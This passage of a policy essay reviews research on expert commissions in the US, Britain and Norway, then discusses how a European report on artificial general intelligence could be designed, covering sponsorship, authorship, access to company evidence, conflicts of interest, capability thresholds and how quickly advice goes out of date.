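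Tama gives two reasons for the difference. Zegart counted what agencies carried out, whereas he counted what presidents and Congress adopted. She also studied a decade without a major intelligence crisis. Both reasons are plausible, and the competing counts of Draghi's recommendations also differ in what they count.

The timing of the count also matters. In January 2001 a commission under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Newspapers barely mentioned the report, and a count in August 2001 would have recorded it as a failure. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman wrote a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and by November 2002 the Department of Homeland Security existed, with about 180,000 employees.

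A report can also attract wide attention without leading to action. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, notes that the Kerner Commission's report on the urban riots of 1967 sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy.

### How Norwegian governments steer their experts

Norway appoints commissions so routinely that researchers can study large numbers of them together. *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2021) combines 26 interviews with data on 413 commissions that reported between 1990 and 2018 and had at least one academic member.

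None of the civil servants interviewed could remember a minister interfering with a commission while it was at work. Ministers steered commissions earlier, by writing the terms of reference and choosing the members. One official recalled a mandate on a health programme that was "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts".

Officials also steered commissions at the start, and kept steering them through the secretariat, which usually does much of the writing. On average, about half of a commission's secretaries (1.72 of 3.5) came from the ministry that had appointed the commission. One academic member said the secretariat had deleted agreed passages and added new ones between meetings. When an academic in charge of a finance ministry commission told the secretaries to follow his instructions and not the ministry's, "they got furious". The finance ministry placed the most of its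 own people on commissions and in secretariats, and the culture ministry placed the fewest.

The evidence about ministers is weaker than the evidence about officials. Hesstvedt and Christensen found that more than a fifth of academic members had served more than once, but only under governments of the left or only under governments of the right. Some of that fifth is due to chance, because if each side appointed half of all commissions and ignored politics, an academic who served twice would serve the same side both times in half of all cases. They also did not test whether control by anyone changed the advice.

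To look for party politics more directly, Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, checked the names of 15,124 appointees on 1,639 commissions against lists of election candidates and political office-holders covering about fifty years. Almost 25% of the appointees had a party affiliation, although governments had appointed only 5% as politicians. By comparison, some 7–8% of Norwegians belong to a party today.

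In Norway, a party's chance of having someone on a commission rose by 6.8 percentage points when it was in government. The advantage was largest just after a new cabinet took office, and after about two and a half years it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect may well be larger elsewhere, because Norway has one of the least politicised civil services in the world.

Party members are not necessarily biased advisers, and governments often appointed their opponents. When only one party had members on a commission, it was an opposition party 48% of the time. That looks more like the British pensions bargain than patronage, and it makes sense in a country where minority governments need opposition votes. Parties also care about what commissions are asked to do. In a 2025 dispute over oil and climate change, Norway's Green Party held up the government's budget until it was promised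 changes to the mandate of a commission on the country's economic future.

These findings make formal independence less reassuring. The UN panel and the Safety Report have strong rules against interference with the text, but in Norway most of the political influence came before drafting began. The Pensions Commission also had a narrow remit and staff borrowed from a ministry, but it still went beyond what the Treasury wanted.

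### Four experiments on public opinion

Tama argues that the public, as well as politicians, take a unanimous report from a respected panel as a sign that a proposal is sound. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, tested the claim about the public in four survey experiments. People did not approve of a president's policy more, or expect it to work better, when it came from a commission than when the president had acted alone.

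One experiment, described in The Conversation, used a real proposal from President Obama's task force on policing that independent investigators examine cases in which police kill civilians. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read that the policy came from the federal government, and another that it came from Obama. The other two read that Obama had followed the task force's recommendation, and one of these also read about the expertise of its two chairs. Neither of these two groups approved of Obama's handling of the issue more than the group that read only that the policy came from him.

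This is a warning to sponsors who hope that a panel's name will win over voters. But the experiments tested a weak kind of endorsement. Obama had appointed the task force himself, and the extra information described the chairs' expertise, not whether they were known to disagree with him. Calvert's theory of biased advisers predicts that an ally's approval will persuade hardly anyone. A fairer test would have used a panel that included well-known opponents. The participants also read only a short summary, whereas people at Britain's Pension Days spent a day working through the evidence.

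Experiments on American government agencies suggest the opposite. *Legitimizing Agencies* reports that people saw policies as more legitimate when experts protected from political pressure had the power to make them. The results may differ because those experts make the decisions, while a commission only advises the politicians who do.

### Where the studies and the cases disagree

The studies and the cases agree most clearly that advocacy after a report is delivered matters. Members of the 9/11 Commission campaigned for their proposals, as two of Warnock's colleagues did for theirs. Harold Brown, who helped lead the lower-scoring intelligence panel that Johnson worked for, told Tama that the panel had not made "a big push". The consultants of 1946 declined a further role, and Baruch then changed their plan. Tama also concludes that a report needs a champion in government, who may appear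 only later, as Lieberman did.

The Warnock committee and the Pensions Commission both succeeded, although no disaster or scandal prompted them and Tama expects commissions of that type to fail. Differences between the American and British political systems may explain this. Most important American laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and it may take a shock to find them, whereas a British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass its own bills. These two may also be rare successes among many little-known British failures, which is the risk of learning from famous cases.

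Tama's finding about narrow mandates also needs some care, because Turner's commission succeeded partly by getting around a remit that was too narrow for the problem. Tama found no clear evidence that fewer recommendations bring more influence, but he thinks a panel should emphasise a handful, because journalists and legislators will rarely discuss more than that. If he is right, the lack of clear priorities among Draghi's hundreds of proposals was a bigger problem than their number.

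More than two-thirds of the American panels Tama studied were unanimous. Unanimity is harder to reach when the members are rivals with something to lose. A 2010 commission on the federal debt had 18 members, 12 of them serving in Congress, and only 11 members backed its plan. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis split along party lines, according to Just Security. Warnock's report shows that a panel can succeed despite dissent if all its members support the central proposal, which in that case was the licensing body.

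Tama recommends appointing eminent people who have left office, because they have less to fear from their own parties. He also mentions, in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, written after the 2021 attack, that one defence bill had just enacted 25 recommendations from the Solarium commission on cybersecurity. Both of its chairs were serving legislators. Retired politicians may find it easier to agree, but serving ones are better placed to get a commission's recommendations into law.

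### What none of this shows about cause

All 51 of Tama's cases are commissions, so he can compare commissions formed after a crisis with those formed in quiet times, but he cannot compare crises that led to a commission with crises that did not. If major reform followed 60% of crises and 20% of quiet periods, whether or not anyone appointed a commission, crisis commissions would look three times as successful as the others even though they had not caused any of the reforms.

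Tama's other results have a similar weakness. A president who has already decided to act can appoint a panel quickly and give it a narrow mandate, and both features would then correlate with success without causing it. Controlling for other variables helps only if the data include the president's intentions, which are hard to observe. His interviews offer some protection against this error, especially when an agency that lost the argument says it lost because of the commission.

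Miller and Reeves assigned people to groups at random, so their experiments can show cause and effect, but only for the opinions of people who have just read a short text. The Norwegian data on parties come closest to a natural experiment, because the same party moves in and out of government. But they only help explain who gets a seat on a commission, not what governments do with the advice.

No government has assigned commissions to problems at random, and none is likely to. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a study of when British politicians appoint inquiries, describes the decision as part of a struggle for political survival, in which an honest investigation can threaten the minister who orders it. Problems that get a commission therefore differ from those that don't, often in ways that also affect whether reform follows.

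## How a report on advanced AI would have to be designed

In December 2025, researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, proposed that the president of the European Commission request a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on Mario Draghi's. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that she had done so or replied. The plan is detailed enough to test against the earlier cases, which suggest that it needs several changes.

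### The AGI Preparedness Report

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and that Europe is not ready. By their figures, European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, and Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power. They want an "AGI Preparedness Report" to answer three questions:

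- How can Europe gain economically from AGI without giving up its sovereignty?
- How can its governments and citizens get ready for very fast change?
- What can it do to keep the wider world stable, safe and prosperous?

The sovereignty question includes which uses of AI Europe must fully control and whether it should build its own frontier models. Preparing society means planning for lost jobs, shrinking income tax revenue and new kinds of attack. The options for international stability range from a market-led system to a global pause once AI passes agreed risk thresholds.

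The lead author would need technical credibility and "the highest political standing", and would report directly to the Commission president. A small team of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and security experts would do the research. To recruit some of them from frontier AI companies, the lead author could offer several times the normal EU salary. Negele and colleagues want the report within about six months, half the time Draghi took. The lead author would then present it to the European Council, where national leaders meet, while diplomats worked on an agreement.

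The salaries would be small compared with the sums at stake. Paying twelve experts €1 million a year each would cost €6 million for six months, which is 0.006% of a €100 billion programme of data centres.

### Why start with a report?

Negele and colleagues give three reasons for commissioning a report before acting. First, mistakes would be expensive, because Europe could waste hundreds of billions of euros on data centres if the technology changed direction, and it might not have time to try again. Second, AGI would affect economic, social and foreign policy at once, so separate plans could conflict. Third, technical details can invalidate a strategy. For example, companies have been shifting computing power from training models to running them for longer on each problem, which could undermine policies designed around training.

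These are good reasons to study huge investments before committing to them, but not to postpone steps that make sense anyway. CFG itself recommended twenty policies in a later study, *AI Preparedness*, without waiting for a report. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The proposal also discusses the objection that Draghi's report led to little, citing the count that put full implementation at 11% after a year. It argues that the report still changed the terms of debate and gave people a standard by which to judge governments. That is true, but an AGI report would need to do more. As the proposal notes, the EU can regulate AI by majority vote, while the budget and tax measures needed to build computing capacity or attract talent still require unanimity. A report that influenced only the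 debate might therefore lead to new rules without the money to go with them.

### What the Commission did instead

In April 2026 the European Commission's AI Office convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI. Over 100 experts from AI developers, investors, universities and think tanks contributed, and officials summarised their views in July. According to the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), the experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They considered computing infrastructure and the energy to power it the most urgent priorities, and wanted frontier AI to become a political priority. The AI Office promised to rank the recommendations and work with others to carry them out.

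This process was quick and gave officials plenty of advice, but it did not produce a report with much authority. No eminent author signed the summary, and it does not represent the Commission's official position. It also attributes most views to "experts" in general, so readers usually can't tell who holds them. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, this matters because a call for public spending on computing is much more informative coming from an economist known for opposing subsidies than from a company that would receive the money.

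The Commission came closer to the Draghi model in June 2026, when it asked Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, for a report on industrial AI. He delivered a first version on 30 November, about four months early, because AI was advancing so quickly. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) describes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. One would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. The Commission says it will review the initiatives.

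Snabe's subject is much narrower than AGI. In September he told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity instead of trying to catch up with American and Chinese models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*). His work therefore overlaps with the question about economic benefits far more than with those about society or international stability.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, told the European Parliament in September that the EU would convene AI companies to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). But those companies would be advising on limits to their own work.

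### Who should ask for it?

The Commission president is the obvious European sponsor, because she can act on some advice herself and propose laws for the rest. But she also backed Draghi's report, and the reforms that needed national governments' consent stalled. Presenting the report to the European Council would make leaders listen but would not ensure their agreement. They commissioned Enrico Letta's report and did not take up its central proposal.

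The British Pensions Commission may be a better model because Tony Blair and his rival Gordon Brown both helped choose its members. Von der Leyen could invite a few governments that disagree about joint spending, or about dependence on American technology, to nominate members. This would take longer to set up and might make the report blander, but it would show early on which proposals those governments could accept.

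Experts can also write a report without an official sponsor. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) comes from a group that took no funding or direction from any company, government or EU institution. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior council, whose members include fellow economist Philippe Aghion. The group was free to write what it liked, but no public official has to respond to the report.

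No European sponsor can commit the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are. Advice on global limits would face the same problem as the atomic plan of 1946, which needed the consent of a government that had no part in writing it. The authors could at least sound out both governments before settling on a proposal.

### One famous author or several?

Few people have both the technical and the political standing that the proposal requires. Former heads of government can seldom judge a claim about how companies train AI models, and few AI scientists could speak directly with 27 national leaders.

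If the sponsor has to choose between political standing and technical expertise in a lead author, political standing probably matters more. Adair Turner was not a pensions specialist, and Tama found that American commissions depended more on credibility than on expertise. But it is risky to give an eminent outsider the final say on a technical field. James Lighthill, for example, badly underestimated what machines could learn. One solution is to pair a lead author who has political standing with a technical deputy who is free to publish a disagreement.

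The choice of authors also depends on what the report may recommend. Support for a large computing budget would be most persuasive if it came from someone known for guarding public money, and support for slowing AI down would be most persuasive if it came from someone known for promoting AI. The sponsor can't know the conclusions in advance, which is another reason to have two or three authors with different reputations.

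### Thirty questions in six months

Negele and colleagues praise Draghi for keeping a narrow scope, but his report covered ten sectors and made hundreds of recommendations. The AI report they propose could easily become as broad, because they divide its three main questions into about 30 more detailed ones, most with several parts. A team that took these one at a time would have less than a week for each.

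They also want the report to explain the overall situation and to set out actions with owners and timelines. The Pensions Commission did these two things a year apart. Six months is probably enough time for a diagnosis and a few decisions, but not for 30 decisions.

A better remit would cover a few decisions on which governments could trade concessions. For example, countries that want joint spending on computing might accept stricter safety checks if the countries that want those checks help pay for the computing. Snabe's report already covers the use of AI in factories and hospitals, so the new report could leave that out.

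The remit should also let the experts question its premise. The remits of the American AI commission and Britain's healthcare commission left little room for this. Asking how Europe can benefit from AGI has the same weakness, although the proposal includes a global pause among the options to consider.

### Access to secrets

A report on advanced AI written in six months would have to rely on voluntary briefings from companies and intelligence services. Public information is the easiest to check but leaves out unreleased models and serious security problems. A legal right to documents would take time to create and would be hard to enforce against companies based elsewhere.

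Companies have reason to be careful about what they share, because the Commission's AI Office also supervises them under the EU's AI Act. Before the work starts, the sponsor would need to promise that regulators will not receive what companies tell the authors, unless it concerns an immediate danger. The authors could then publish a list of companies that refused to take part.

Secret evidence makes errors harder to catch. In 1946 so few people could check the atomic consultants' work that a weak argument about "denatured" uranium got past review. A second group with the same access should therefore test any technical claim that a major recommendation depends on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. Under this system, reviewers would see the full evidence, and the public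 would at least learn which conclusions depend on secret evidence.

Europe also has few people who can check a company's claims by testing its models. *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), a joint statement by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, says Europe must expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. Until it does, a report will have to borrow evaluators from elsewhere.

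### Staff who talk to outsiders

The report's authors will not learn from official briefings what a company's own staff are worried about. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over how they handled sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

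Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But people at any AI company who read about the dispute may decide that talking to an outside investigator is risky, even when their employer has approved it in general terms.

Whistleblower laws offer only partial protection. California's covers only employees in safety roles who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, so it may not cover an engineer who has doubts about a test result. The sponsor should ask each company to sign an agreement before the work begins. The agreement would list the subjects staff may discuss with the authors, set rules for protecting sensitive details such as security flaws, and bar the company from punishing anyone who follows it. Staff should also be able to talk to the authors without a manager present. A company could still break the agreement, but the dispute would then be about a written rule.

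### Experts from AI companies

The report would need people who have built frontier models, and most of them work for companies with a large stake in the result. The proposal would put some of them on the team and shield the lead author from industry pressure, but its recommendations include no rules on conflicts of interest.

Snabe's appointment shows how hard such rules are to get right. He is unpaid, and the Commission checked for conflicts beforehand. He suspended his roles on an advisory board at Google Cloud and the board of the software company C3.ai, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. But he was still chairman of Siemens when he delivered the blueprint, as Bracy notes in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*. Siemens makes industrial technology and could gain a lot from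 a European push for industrial AI.

Centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned von der Leyen's choice of AI envoy, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, wrote that Siemens had helped to weaken the AI Act only weeks earlier. Anyone would expect him to call for simpler rules, so such a call should not change many minds, though none of this makes his advice wrong.

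The earlier cases suggest three possible roles for company experts:

| Role | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full members with a vote | The US National Security Commission on AI | Critics can say that companies wrote the advice |
| Advisers without a vote or veto | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Companies may give less time to work they can't control |
| Commenters on a draft | The International AI Safety Report | They see mistakes late |

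Industry experts should probably serve as advisers without a vote, because the report may recommend limits on their employers. In the *Transformative AI Strategy* group, the other contributors were free to ignore industry experts' comments. Authors with a vote should publish their financial interests, make no new AI investments while they serve, and wait a year or so before joining a company that the report affects. These rules are easier to justify if the authors are paid well, because unpaid authors have to earn a living elsewhere.

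### Owners, deadlines and draft law

Negele and colleagues want every action to have a clear owner, a realistic timeline and identified resources. In California, the experts left the details of outside assessment vague, and lawmakers dropped the audits.

For each major recommendation, the authors should also state which body decides and by what kind of vote. A minister could then see that an audit rule needs a qualified majority and a common fund needs every government's agreement. Draft legal text would help most with the audit rule. Drafts helped the American AI commission get its cheaper proposals into law but did not secure large budgets. In the EU, only the European Commission can formally propose a law, so its lawyers should help with the drafting, but the authors should decide what the text is meant to achieve.

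### How quickly would it go out of date?

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its tasks, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. If a team had started a six-month report in March and used the early scores as an example of what AI could not do, the report would have come out in September and the example would have been wrong by November.

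Draghi's proposals had an average horizon of 33 months, about four times the eight months between those scores. One test is a poor measure of general progress, partly because developers can train their models for it. The length of the tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to the UN panel. That figure is broader, though it too covers only certain software tasks.

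The table below applies that figure to different kinds of report. It assumes that authors stop collecting evidence two months before they publish, except for the rapid panel, which takes two weeks in all.

| Form | Oldest evidence in use | Growth in task length by then | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large report, carried out after 33 months | 35 months | 32 to 430 times | Power grids, taxes, alliances |
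| The same report with yearly updates | 14 months | 4 to 11 times | Budgets and investment plans |
| The same report with six-monthly updates | 8 months | 2 to 4 times | Safety rules and thresholds |
| Standing body that reports every three months | 5 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times | Monitoring AI capabilities |
| Rapid panel | Two weeks | 5% to 8% | One narrow technical question |

The ranges hold only if the trend continues, which nobody can guarantee. They also overstate how quickly some kinds of advice go out of date. A list of what AI can't do may be wrong within months, but a new power line takes years to build and will probably be useful whichever company has the best model.

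Updates help only if someone can act on them. California's yearly review of its AI law, for example, can only recommend that the legislature amend the law. A standing body can likewise publish new evidence every few months without ever forcing a decision.

A panel can report very quickly if its question is narrow enough. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its models had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, dated its initial assessment the same month, so it almost certainly saw the work in advance. The panel found that the new attack did not break the main US standards, expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue switching to the new methods. But it was answering a technical question about a published result, and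 a similar panel could not decide in two weeks how to pay for pensions if AI replaces much of the workforce.

The most practical design would combine these forms. The lead author would write one short report on the decisions that change slowly, and a small permanent staff would update the evidence every six months. Experts who had already agreed to serve could form a panel within days of an unexpected development.

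The start date matters as much as the form. If von der Leyen had commissioned a six-month report in December 2025, and governments had then taken 33 months to act, the average for Draghi's recommendations, the typical recommendation would have taken effect in March 2029. Starting in January 2027 would move that to April 2030, after the proposal's window for AGI opens. Snabe allows even less time, giving Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

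### Thresholds that trigger action

Governments could also agree in advance on what to do if AI reaches a certain capability. Negele and colleagues raise this as a question when discussing emergency procedures for faster decisions. Their possible triggers include AI that can work alone on month-long tasks, widespread job disruption, and credible demonstrations that people could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe.

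The 14-day limit on embryo research worked partly because inspectors could check it against laboratory records. AI capabilities are harder to measure. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. A rule that took effect at 80% would apply to the model under the first setup but not the second.

A usable trigger therefore has to specify the test, the setup, who runs it and what happens next. The response should be proportionate to the test's reliability. For example, a high score might automatically require an independent safety review within 30 days, while a halt to development would need a vote. Using more than one test would make the trigger harder to game.

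Governments will find it easiest to agree on thresholds before anyone can reach them, as with the embryo limit. If they want a threshold to last, they should also decide in advance what evidence would justify raising it.

### Dissent and follow-up

A report by a single author can make one clear argument, but it doesn't show how many experts disagree. Mary Warnock's committee avoided this problem by publishing its dissents. *Transformative AI Strategy* had its editorial lead settle disagreements and stated that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. This approach is quicker, but readers can't tell which recommendations had broad support.

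An AGI report could keep one lead author and still publish how each senior expert voted on the main recommendations. It should also publish each expert's forecasts as probabilities, because calling AGI "plausible" between 2030 and 2040 could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If ten experts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at anywhere between 5% and 80%, a finance minister would learn much more from their individual numbers than from the word "plausible".

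The Commission president should promise, before she sees the text, to answer each recommendation in writing within three months and to give reasons for any refusal. Congress required something similar of the Pentagon. The authors should also stay available until the first important votes, so that they can defend the plan against changes like those Bernard Baruch made in 1946.

### The case against

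A report can be an excuse for delay. The Expert Forum, Snabe, the *Transformative AI Strategy* group and the EU's scientific and ethics advisers all produced documents in the second half of 2026, so Europe already has plenty of advice. Another report is worth commissioning only if it can do something these could not, such as getting governments with conflicting interests to accept a common plan. If no government will nominate a member or discuss a bargain, the Commission would do better to spend the six months hiring experts and drafting laws that need only a majority.

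Industry could also capture the report. Conflict-of-interest rules would only partly prevent this, because even a scrupulous author depends on companies for facts about their newest models. Trade unions, consumer groups and independent scientists should therefore get to question the companies' evidence before the authors rely on it. These groups would still know less than the companies, so the authors should say which important claims no one outside the companies has been able to test.

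False certainty is harder to guard against. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on how best to model AI's risks. Methods from the nuclear industry depend on engineers being able to list most of the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. A famous author could make a weak estimate look solid, as Lighthill did, and governments might then build expensive plans around it.

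A report on advanced AI could recommend policies that work in several possible futures. CFG's researchers tested more than 40 policies against five scenarios, which ranged from a slowdown in AI progress to AI that automates its own development, and kept the 20 that did best. But CFG wrote the scenarios itself, and a policy can do well in all five and still fail in a future that nobody imagined. This method also doesn't produce political agreement. One of the 20 policies is a unified European capital market, which Draghi had already recommended and which CFG rates as very urgent but politically difficult.

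An unelected author would be advising on taxes, jobs and defence, in a report whose authority is meant to make that advice hard to refuse. Under the proposal, the report would go to the Commission president and national leaders, but the European Parliament would have no particular role, although most EU laws need its approval. Elected politicians would still take the decisions, but they would have less real choice if the report arrived as a finished package with a warning that time was running out.

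Parliament should therefore hold public hearings while the authors can still change their minds. Snabe's blueprint is open for comment, but only now that he has presented its recommendations. California's experts published a draft and revised it over the next three months. To do the same within six months, an AGI report would need a complete draft by the end of the third month.
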